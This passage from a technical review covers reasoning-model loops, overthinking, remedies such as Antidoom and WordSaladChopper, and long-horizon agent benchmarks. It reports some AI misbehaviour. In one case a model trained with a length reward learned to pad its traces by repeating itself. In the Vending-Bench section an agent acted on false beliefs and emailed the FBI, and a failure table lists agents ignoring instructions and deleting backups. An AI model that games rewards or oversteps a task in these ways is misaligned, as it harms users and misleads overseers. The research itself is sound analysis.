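To separate the two causes in real data, let *M*(*T*) be the accuracy among traces still running at length *T*, and *M*(*T*′) the accuracy among those still running at a later length *T*′. Then take only the traces that will still be running at *T*′ and measure how accurate they were at the earlier length *T*. Call this *R*. Adding and subtracting *R* gives

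*M*(*T*′) − *M*(*T*) = [*M*(*T*′) − *R*] + [*R* − *M*(*T*)].

The first bracket compares the same traces at two lengths, so it measures how their answers changed. The second compares two groups of traces at the same length, so it measures the effect of some traces having finished. In the example, *R* is 50%, so the first bracket is 50 − 50 = 0 and the second is 50 − 75 = −25.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to small open models on MATH-500 problems, forcing an answer every 512 tokens up to a cap of 4,096. The table shows the changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The last row covers a separate run from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

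| Model | Accuracy among running traces | Change in answers within traces | Effect of traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, longer run | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

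In every row, answers within the traces improved on average, and where the overall curve fell, it fell because traces finished. The 7B model's 20-point improvement is the sum of the changes over four intervals, each with fewer traces than the last, so no single group of traces improved by that much.

The survivor effect probably explains another result by Caldarella and colleagues. The chance that a model was still right dropped to about 20% roughly 100 lines after its first right answer. But the traces averaged only 17 lines, and by the paper's averages, about 87% of those that ever gave a right answer also ended with one. The 20% figure therefore seems to describe a few unusually long traces.

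The decomposition can also miss changes, for better or worse, between a trace's last checkpoint and its final answer. A trace that gives the right answer at 2,048 tokens, goes wrong at 2,300 and finishes at 2,400 isn't running at the next checkpoint, so the first bracket excludes it. The second counts it as a right trace that finished. Measuring answer abandonment therefore requires following traces to their final answers.

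### Continuing from 379 right answers

Zhou and colleagues did this with the 1.5B model. They took every trace that gave a correct forced answer within its first 2,048 tokens and marked the first checkpoint where it did so, regardless of how the trace ended. This gave 379 starting points, and the model wrote four new continuations from each.

The model's immediate answer was right at all 379 points, so every continuation that ended in a wrong answer counts as a loss. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and at least two of the four lost it at 13.

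In a larger sample of 2,936 traces on 367 problems, 100 traces had a right answer early but ended wrong, and just ten problems accounted for 40% of these losses. Many of the losses may be failures to stop. When the researchers ran 96 more continuations from 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, 85 reached the token cap and needed a forced final answer, compared with 28 of 96 from 12 comparable points whose traces had ended right.

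In another test, the researchers inserted a sentence at 90 of the starting points that announced an earlier error and gave a wrong answer as the correction. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let the model continue, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. Serval's counter had carried an inserted error forward, but a model solving a short mathematics problem can work out the answer again from the question. If the software had stopped these traces when the current answer changed, it would have kept a temporary mistake as the final answer.

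Temporary changes were also common without any interference. About 10% of traces by the 1.5B and 7B models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one at some checkpoint, but most of these recovered, and only about 3.5% gave a correct forced answer and then ended with a wrong one. Counting every switch therefore overstates how often models permanently abandon correct answers.

### How much early stopping can gain

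To find the upper limit on what early stopping could gain, Zhou and colleagues stopped each trace at its first correct forced answer and let traces that never produced one run to the end. No practical rule could do this because it requires knowing the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% in the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% in the 7B model, with 39% fewer tokens. The test sets had 110 and 80 traces, so each gain comes from only two traces. None of the practical stopping rules they tested, 44 on the smaller model and 21 on the larger, raised accuracy while saving tokens.

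Caldarella and colleagues used the same kind of ideal stopping and found gains of 20 to 33 points on text questions. Part of this difference comes from how often the researchers made the model answer. Zhou and colleagues forced at most eight answers per trace, while Caldarella and colleagues often forced more than a hundred. Zhou and colleagues also compared different intervals on 240 traces. They found five traces that lost a correct answer when they checked every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they checked every 256. The two extra traces had each held a correct answer only briefly.

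The tasks also differed, and this may matter more. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, mostly problems that their models usually solved. Guan and colleagues found a fall of 1.8 points on similar problems but much larger falls on science and programming questions. Sampling error inflates those larger figures but probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Models may be more likely to abandon a correct answer when they can't verify it by calculation.

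Caldarella and colleagues found that simple early stopping doesn't prevent harmful overthinking. When they ended each trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for five lines, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. However, these figures can't describe the same set of traces. Accuracy and the harmful overthinking rate add up to the share of traces that ever gave a right answer, and cutting traces short can't raise that share from 76.6% to 82.7%.

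The evidence so far suggests that stopping early could save many tokens, but that harmful overthinking on mathematics is rare in the models Zhou and colleagues tested. Their experiment with new continuations is the best designed of these studies, because it did not choose points by their outcome or compare different groups of traces. But it covers only one small model, and no model in the paper has more than 8 billion parameters. In a further test on AIME 2024, no trace abandoned a correct answer, but only 12 of the 120 traces reached one early enough to abandon it.

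The evidence is also weak for long traces. In the run with 16,384 tokens, the estimated improvement within traces was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 21.8. In that run, 3.3% of traces lost an early correct answer, compared with 2.5% when the researchers cut the same traces at 4,096 tokens. These results don't rule out a greater risk in much longer traces, or in tasks such as software repair, where an agent can spoil a correct fix.

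### A test at 100,000 tokens

A similar experiment on leading models would require access to their raw traces and the ability to restart a model from any point in a trace. Outside researchers have neither for the main commercial models, so the developers would have to run the experiment or let outside researchers run it. Large open models could serve as a substitute.

Suitable problems are also hard to find. They must take around 100,000 tokens, have short answers that a program can check, and be easy enough that the model often has the right answer well before the end. The program-equivalence proofs in Lin and Chen's benchmark are long enough, but nearly all runs failed, so there would be few right answers for the model to abandon. A formal proof also wouldn't fit in a forced answer of a few dozen tokens.

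The researchers would have to fix the spacing of the checkpoints in advance and choose starting points without looking at how the traces ended. At each checkpoint, they could sample several forced answers, using half to select the points and the other half to measure accuracy there. This would remove the bias from lucky answers. The token cap would have to be far above 100,000, so that a trace that never stops isn't confused with one that settles on a wrong answer.

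Compute would not be a serious obstacle. Four continuations from each of 379 points, averaging 50,000 tokens each, would total about 76 million tokens. Guan and colleagues generated 70.5 billion reasoning tokens for their benchmark, almost a thousand times as many.

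## Trials of remedies for loops and runaway traces

Stopping a trace early gains little accuracy if the trace would have ended with the right answer anyway, but a looping trace often reaches the token cap without giving any answer. Breaking the loop should raise accuracy if the loop blocks an answer the model could otherwise reach, but should only produce a shorter wrong answer if the model loops because it has no other approach to try. Trials of remedies can help separate these explanations if they measure accuracy as well as loops.

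### Sampling settings and penalties

The model card for Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) recommends a temperature of 1 for reasoning, with nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.95 and no penalty on repeated tokens. The recommended temperature for the older Qwen3 8B was 0.6. The example code in *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*, a copy of the model card for a small reasoning model by Liquid AI, uses a temperature of 0.1 and a mild repetition penalty. Such a low temperature would be risky in a model prone to loops, but Liquid AI had already trained most of the loops out of this one.

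One user reported on Qwen's discussion page that Qwen3.8-27B reasoned for 20,000 to 55,000 tokens about a software project before writing any code. According to the user, neither changing the temperature nor using the low-effort setting shortened the reasoning. This may not have been a loop, since Qwen advises allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning on agent tasks.

Penalties act on the score that the model gives each token before the software converts scores into probabilities. Raising a score by 1 multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7. There are three common penalties:

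- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared.
- A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each earlier appearance.
- A repetition penalty divides positive scores of earlier tokens by a factor such as 1.1, and multiplies negative ones by it.

A presence penalty of 1.5 divides a repeated token's odds against new alternatives by about 4.5. If a looping token has odds of 400 to 1, as Chen and Wang measured, the penalty reduces them to about 89 to 1. The chance that the model repeats a 20-token sentence again then falls from 95% to 80%, so the loop lasts about four more copies on average instead of 19. The penalty has no effect if the alternatives have also appeared, because it then lowers every score equally.

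A frequency penalty can cause errors in a calculation because it makes a digit less likely each time the trace uses it. Once a trace has used the digit 1 fifty times, a penalty of 0.1 per appearance divides the odds of another 1 by about 150, even where 1 is the only correct digit. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested all three penalties on R1-Distill-Qwen 7B at a temperature of 0.6.

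| Penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Presence | 89.8% | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Repetition | 87.2% | 25.8% | 49.5% |
| Frequency | 43.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% |

Xie and colleagues consider all three too unpredictable to use. That seems too harsh on the presence penalty, which lowered scores by at most one point on any test. Qwen recommends the penalty for reducing endless repetition, but warns that high values can make a model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

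Code also has to repeat names and symbols. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) tested a presence penalty on programming problems, using a damaged model. The original model has 122 billion parameters, and each layer contains 256 small subnetworks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Jha deleted 192 experts from every layer and left the other 64 unchanged. The damaged model looped until it reached the cap on 44 of 120 problems, and the intact model did so on none.

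Both models used the same compressed format, so the deletion must have caused the loops. This is strong evidence that errors in a model's predictions can produce loops, as Pipis and colleagues argue, although these errors came from the deletion rather than training.

The presence penalty cut the number of loops from 44 to 25 and raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86. The penalty had to cover the last 20,480 tokens. The software's default covers only the last 64, so when a repeated passage is longer than that, each token has left the window by the time the model repeats it. On a second set of 124 problems, the penalty raised the number solved only from 74 to 80, which could be chance.

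### Cutting the loop

Software can also watch for a loop and interrupt it. Xie and colleagues' tool, WordSaladChopper, works in four steps:

1. It treats each paragraph of the trace as a unit.
2. At the end of each paragraph, a small classifier reads the model's hidden state and estimates whether the text has become repetitive.
3. After two repetitive paragraphs in a row (five if they are very short), the tool cuts the trace.
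4. It adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and lets the model write up to 4,000 more tokens, or 8,000 in some AIME tests.

To label the classifier's training data, the researchers looked for paragraphs almost identical in meaning to an earlier one, found where a run of them began, and marked everything after that point as repetitive. On the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, the classifier was 88% to 94% accurate in seven of eight tests and 78% in the eighth, AIME at a temperature of 0.6. The result shows only that the hidden state contains information about repetition, although Xie and colleagues describe models as "self-aware" when they loop.

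The tool saves many tokens but hardly changes accuracy. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Distilled model | Greedy | Greedy, loops cut | T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 72.2% (8,126) | 72.6% (4,253) | 81.6% (4,485) |
| Qwen 7B | 87.6% (4,925) | 86.8% (3,399) | 90.8% (3,597) |
| Llama 8B | 79.2% (5,556) | 80.4% (3,684) | 83.6% (3,899) |

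Cutting a greedy trace after it has begun to loop saves about as many tokens as using random sampling from the start. Random sampling also raises accuracy by three to nine points, while cutting recovers almost none of that gain, so most of the cut traces still ended in wrong answers. This is probably because the model has to continue from text that still contains the reasoning that led to the loop.

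At a temperature of 0.6, cutting traces without the extra attempt lowered the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 37.9% to 29.2%, so some of the interrupted traces would have reached the right answer. With the extra attempt, accuracy rose to 37.9% in one of the paper's tables and 36.3% in another.

Jha instead discarded the whole trace. The software stopped a reply once the same passage had appeared about six times in a row, then started again with a new random seed, for up to three attempts per problem. The stopping rule uses only the reply's text. On saved replies, it would have stopped 72 of the 74 that had run to the length limit and wrongly stopped 2 of the 360 that went on to pass. On 130 new problems, the damaged model solved 89 on the first attempt and 104 within three attempts.

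Many of these loops therefore occurred by chance on problems that the model could solve. A fresh start may work better than a cut because it removes the failed reasoning. This would fit Feng and colleagues' finding that failed attempts left in the context reduce accuracy. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and Jha's model was allowed up to three full attempts.

Fresh starts helped much less when the damage was worse. After the same treatment, another model, Laguna-S-2.1, looped in 220 of 293 attempts and solved 36 of the 130 problems, compared with 119 for the intact version. Jha also tried to suppress loops by editing the output of four attention heads that were especially active in looping text. The number of solved problems rose from 71 to 81 on the set used to design the edit, but fell from 74 to 68 on new problems. Those heads may take part in the repetition without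 causing it.

Another option is to force an answer when the token budget runs out. jiguack's *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* (August 2026) reports a test of this on 49 AIME problems with Qwen3.5-9B. The software closed the reasoning and wrote "The final answer is", and the model filled in the value. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 71.4%. Of 22 runs that had failed to stop, 8 now gave the right answer and 14 still did not. No answer that had been right became wrong.

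### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Antidoom, a method that Liquid AI published in July 2026, changes the model at the point where a loop begins. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes the procedure:

1. The model answers prompts chosen to provoke loops, at a low temperature.
2. A program looks for passages of at least 60 characters that repeat at least four times.
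3. In each loop, the program marks the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token.
4. It takes up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that position as the preferred ones.
5. Training raises the scores of the preferred tokens relative to the rejected one, and holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores.
6. Training stops early, typically once the preferred tokens win in 35% of the examples.

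In the digit problem, suppose the model has written "The other two digits add up to 8" and is about to repeat it. The second "The" becomes the rejected token, and the preferred tokens might include "List" and "If". Nobody checks whether the preferred tokens lead to the right answer, so the training doesn't teach the model any mathematics.

After Antidoom training, the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B on a mix of reasoning prompts fell from 22.9% to 1% with greedy decoding. The rate for an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. Liquid AI says benchmark scores rose for both models, markedly for Qwen, and attributes the increase in its own model entirely to reduced looping. It did not compare Antidoom with similar training at randomly chosen positions, which would have tested that explanation.

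However, a change in the effect of temperature supports it. Before the training, Liquid AI's model scored better at higher temperatures. Afterwards, both models scored best close to greedy decoding and worse near a temperature of 1. If higher temperatures had helped mainly by increasing exploration, they should still have helped after the training.

The most common token at the start of a loop was "the" (11.4% of cases), followed by "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%) and "Wait" (2.6%). Words of hesitation start only a small share of loops, although "the" may lead the list because it is so common in general. Removing one set of starting tokens can also expose others. Liquid AI sometimes needed several rounds, and training for too long often created new loops. This suggests that the method prevents particular tokens from starting loops without fixing the underlying problem.

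jiguack tested the method independently on 153 MATH-500 problems that had supplied no training examples. The penalty in the table is a repetition penalty of 1.1.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Loops | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token cap, no remedy | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| 8,000-token cap, penalty | 12.4% | 63.4% |
| 32,000-token cap, no remedy | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| 32,000-token cap, Antidoom | 34.0% | 86.9% |
| 32,000-token cap, Antidoom and penalty | 16.3% | 85.0% |

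At the 32,000-token cap, Antidoom led to 36 fewer looping runs and 22 more right answers (25 gained, 3 lost). Average output fell from 15,671 tokens to 8,401. Adding the penalty removed another 27 loops but gained no right answers, so those loops had not been preventing right answers. In 18 of the untrained runs, looping could not lower accuracy because the model had already given the right answer and then kept rechecking it until the cap.

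The remaining 34% is far above Liquid AI's 1%, but the models, prompts and definitions of a loop all differ. Retraining is also noisy. Two runs with identical settings scored 66 and 72 on a 100-problem test.

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* comes closer to testing exposure bias. It compressed Qwen3-0.6B to under three bits per parameter and retrained it on fixed texts with guidance from a teacher model. After this retraining, 70% of the compressed model's responses to 200 MATH-500 problems ended in repetition. The model then trained on solutions it wrote itself, with the teacher scoring every token. Repetition fell to 17% and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the uncompressed model's 27.2%.

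For the same number of training steps, more training on fixed texts improved reasoning much less than the second stage did. This supports exposure bias as a cause, although the second stage also rewarded correct answers. Even after the second stage, 53% of responses hit the token cap, and at least 36% of all responses ran out of tokens without ending in a loop.

### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning can create repetition as well as remove it. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that favored short correct answers over long ones, but penalized long wrong answers less than short ones to encourage more thought on hard problems. With enough training, the model lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself.

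Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated sequences of tokens during training. The penalty worked best when it applied only to the repeated tokens rather than the whole trace, probably because the model could then learn which text had caused it. Traces were shorter and benchmark scores were higher than with the same reward and no penalty. The researchers report no loop rate, so it is unclear how many traces that would have looped reached right answers instead. Repetition was worse when accuracy during training was low, so the reward seems to have encouraged repetition on questions that the model had not learned to solve.

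Liquid AI measured loops after each stage of training its 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model, as Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) reports.

| After this stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning traces | 15.74% |
| Further training on example traces | 14.98% |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning with a repetition penalty | 0.36% |

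In the third stage, the model wrote six responses to each prompt, and any looping response became the rejected one. Training the model to copy examples barely reduced loops, while training it on its own output removed most of them, as exposure bias would predict. But the later stages also penalized loops directly, which could have reduced them even if exposure bias wasn't the cause. Liquid AI doesn't report accuracy for each stage.

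*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-8B with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good solution. The new method assigns rewards to individual steps. On 960 AIME 2025 responses, the loop rate was 48.1% with the older method and 26.5% with the new one. The paper reports accuracy separately for looping and other responses, and combining its figures gives an overall accuracy of about 39% with the older method and 50% with the new one.

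Accuracy among responses without loops was almost the same (53.4% and 52.8%), so the improvement came from fewer looping responses and better results among the looping responses that remained. However, the study's definition of a loop, any response with more than 20 self-correction phrases, also covers a lot of useful checking.

DASH, the segment-level method in *Know When to Stop* (July 2026), addresses traces that reach a right answer and then change to a wrong one. It divides a trace at each place where the model states an answer and gives each segment its own advantage, whereas standard GRPO gives the whole trace one advantage. Suppose a trace on the digit problem states 36, then 28, then 7. The text between 36 and 28 gets a positive advantage because it led to the right answer, 28, and the text between 28 and 7 gets a negative one. The text before 36 gets a small positive advantage because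 the trace did reach 28.

| Training of Nemotron-4B | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 57.0% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% |
| DR-GRPO (a variant that corrects a length bias) | 58.1% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 59.5% |

The gains from DASH are small, and on AIME 2025 DR-GRPO did better without it (50.3% against 47.5%), although the researchers claim the best result there in their conclusion. Average length hardly changed when they added DASH to DR-GRPO. They did not measure a loop rate, so the study can't show whether DASH prevents loops. The results do suggest that giving every token the same credit explains only a small part of the errors on these tests.

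### How to measure a loop rate

A team that wants to measure the loop rate of an open model could proceed as follows.

1. Choose about 500 problems in mathematics, science and programming, at several levels of difficulty, with answers that a program can check. None should have appeared in training against loops. jiguack had to withdraw earlier results because 70 of 100 test problems had supplied training examples. Problems designed to provoke loops, like those in *Circular Reasoning*, need a separate rate, and problems whose right answer is itself repetitive should be left out.

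2. Run the model with greedy decoding, with the developer's recommended settings, and at a temperature of 1 without cut-offs. Turn penalties off unless the developer recommends them, and publish every setting.

3. Generate one response per problem with greedy decoding and two at each of the other settings. More problems are better than more samples, because responses to the same problem tend to loop together. With *n* problems, *m* samples of each, a loop rate *q* and a correlation *c* between samples of the same problem, the 95% margin of error is about

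   1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) / (*nm*)).

If *q* is 5% and *c* is 0.5, 1,000 responses give a margin of 1.7 percentage points when they come from 500 problems sampled twice each, but 3.2 points when they come from 100 problems sampled ten times each.

4. Set a cap of at least 64,000 tokens, and raise it if many responses reach it while still making progress. The team can then calculate the loop rate at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens from the same responses, which shows how much the result depends on the cap.

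5. Flag exact loops with a text rule such as Jha's, then read the flagged responses and all others that reached the cap. Suppose the rule flags 60 of 1,000 responses and 54 are real loops. Another 80 reached the cap, and 20 of those were circling in different words. The team should report 5.4% exact loops, 2.0% semantic circling and 6.0% other cut-off responses. A rule that nobody has checked can mislead. The one in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* flagged 56.8% of responses by the original Qwen3-8B, and the flagged responses were right more often than the others.

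6. To test a remedy, run the original model a second time as well. Jha found that simply rerunning the damaged model rescued about as many problems that had hit the limit as retraining did. For each response that looped before the remedy, record whether the new one is right, wrong or still looping. Count a missing answer as wrong. jiguack's scoring program had reduced one correct answer, "east", to an empty string, so it gave full marks to a run that never finished.

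## Agents on long tasks: benchmarks, logs and case reports

In most long unattended work, a model runs as an agent that reads files, runs programs or sends messages, and may write a reasoning trace before each action. Each action brings in information from outside the model, such as an error message from a faulty program. If a run outgrows the model's context, the software drops or summarizes old text, which removes past mistakes along with facts the agent may still need. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a wrong line in a proof, because an agent that deletes a customer's files may have no way to restore them.

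### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can keep a simple business going. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model's input includes only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

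Most runs used about 25 million tokens, or about 12,500 per message. Most of these must be recent history that the model reread before each action, so the models wrote far fewer than 25 million tokens.

The table shows some of the results, with five runs per model. Net worth includes cash and unsold stock.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
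| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the human on average, but in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived and tried to stock them. It also treated ten days without sales as enough to end the business. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced by email that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

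Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the context filled up, and concluded that memory limits were probably not the cause. Their evidence is weak because a 30,000-token window fills early and then stays full, so an agent could lose an important fact at any time after that. In the run in which the model emailed the FBI, the breakdown began with a false belief about a delivery. The model's alarmed emails then became part of its context, which may have led it to write more of them, as in self-conditioning.

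The models in this test are long out of date. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents each run one machine and compete with each other. *AutoVend* (2026) describes both, along with newer tests in which agents run a supermarket or several online stores with a shared warehouse.

### Agents that spoil a correct fix

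An agent can overwrite its own good work, so a program that passed its tests earlier may later fail them. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in agents' attempts to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. They compared each agent's edits with a reference fix.

They examined 914 failed runs in which an agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. In 363 of them (39.7%), the agent had reached the right code and then lost its progress, which they call coherence collapse. It takes two forms:

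- **Confused thrashing (29.1% of the 914 runs):** the agent edits the right file at least three times, but none of these edits survives in the final version.
- **Near-correct corrupted (10.6%):** one edit shares more than half of its tokens with the reference fix, and a later edit overwrites or damages it.

Coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest. Nearly all of this increase came from thrashing. Part of the increase follows from the definition of thrashing, since a run with only two edits can't qualify. Harder bugs may explain some of the rest.

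Agents later spoiled about the same share of near-correct fixes at every run length. If each additional step carried the same risk, we would expect them to spoil more in longer runs. The label "near-correct" is generous, since only five of the 97 edits were identical to the reference fix and another 25 were close to it. Nearly all the others matched it only in part.

Kim and colleagues resubmitted the five identical fixes, and all five passed the tests. Software that saved good versions could therefore have made these runs succeed, but it would have needed to recognize those versions without seeing the reference fix. Even saving all 30 identical or close fixes would have helped only about 2% of the roughly 1,600 failed runs classified in this set-up.

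### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes 50 actions to do it. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one.

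One study collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model then labelled the failures using seven categories.

| Type of failure | Example or meaning |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Told to change permissions on all files except the user's own, the agent changes every file |
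| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data |
| Accumulated errors | Earlier mistakes carry over into later steps |
| Memory limitation | The agent's memory doesn't hold or supply what it needs |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent drops a constraint that it was given earlier |

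As tasks got longer, planning and memory failures became the main types of failure. Some of this shift is unsurprising, because an agent has few chances to forget anything in a three-step task. The number of steps agents could handle also varied widely. A robot agent could fail completely on a task with three consecutive steps, while web agents could still handle tasks of similar length.

The labels are also partly a matter of judgement. On a sample of 40 runs, the human experts' agreement with each other was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the model's agreement with the human labels was 0.84. One run can have several labels, since an agent that forgets a constraint will often make a bad plan as a result.

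*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) is a harder test of sustained work, in which agents must work out the hidden rules of three environments by experiment. Runs averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls in the standard version, and more than 200,000 tokens and 400 calls in the largest. Human participants scored much higher than the agents, and simply scaling up did not solve the problem.

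Luo and colleagues identified eight types of error and attributed them to a lack of basic abilities and to what they call in-context locking. This term apparently means that an agent stays committed to what its context already contains. If so, an agent may keep a wrong idea even after it receives outside information that should correct it.

### A query that ran 254 times

Agents can loop by repeating actions as well as text. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes two cases at the software company Funnel, where an agent answers questions about company data. In one run, the open model GLM-5.2 sent the same successful database query 113 times, and in another it did so 254 times. In one of the cases, the agent was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows.

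Every reply was accurate, but none indicated that repeating the query would never return more rows. The company had been comparing GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 on randomly assigned tasks. GLM-5.2 responded more than twice as fast per call, but it made an average of 19 tool calls per task, compared with Claude's 11, and took 14% longer overall.

This is a case report, so it shows that such loops happen but not how often. Some of the agent's saved instructions also referred to tables that didn't exist, and Claude worked around most of these faults. The report recommends labelling partial results clearly, detecting repeated calls and limiting how much an agent can do in one run.

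### The half-life model

Counting actions is a poor way to compare tasks of different kinds, so METR measures a task by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of this human time. The formula is the *p*ᵗ model with minutes in place of steps. If *T*₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

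*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*₅₀).

To find the 80% horizon, set *S* to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

*T*₈₀ = *T*₅₀ × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 × *T*₅₀.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model also implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

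Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Humans seemed to do better on long tasks. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may combine people of different ability.

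Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ).

Here *λ* sets the time scale, and *k* determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. With *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, or about 9 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

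A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, and METR's data show large differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports on a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs (METR's usual number) would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks.

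These models also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is the same as a one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested this assumption with a chain of calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. With gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in a 96-step task than in a 48-step task.

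A longer task can therefore be harder from the start. Later experiments traced most of the effect in Qwen3-8B, and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b, to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The same paper reanalysed METR's repeated runs, allowing for differences between tasks, and found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. But the reanalysis depends on the assumption contradicted by the experiments.

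### Horizons of more than a day

Meanwhile, agents have become able to complete much longer tasks. The best public model had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

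A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, not how long an agent can work coherently. Agents are typically several times faster than experts on the tasks they complete. METR also excludes long lists of separate jobs. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

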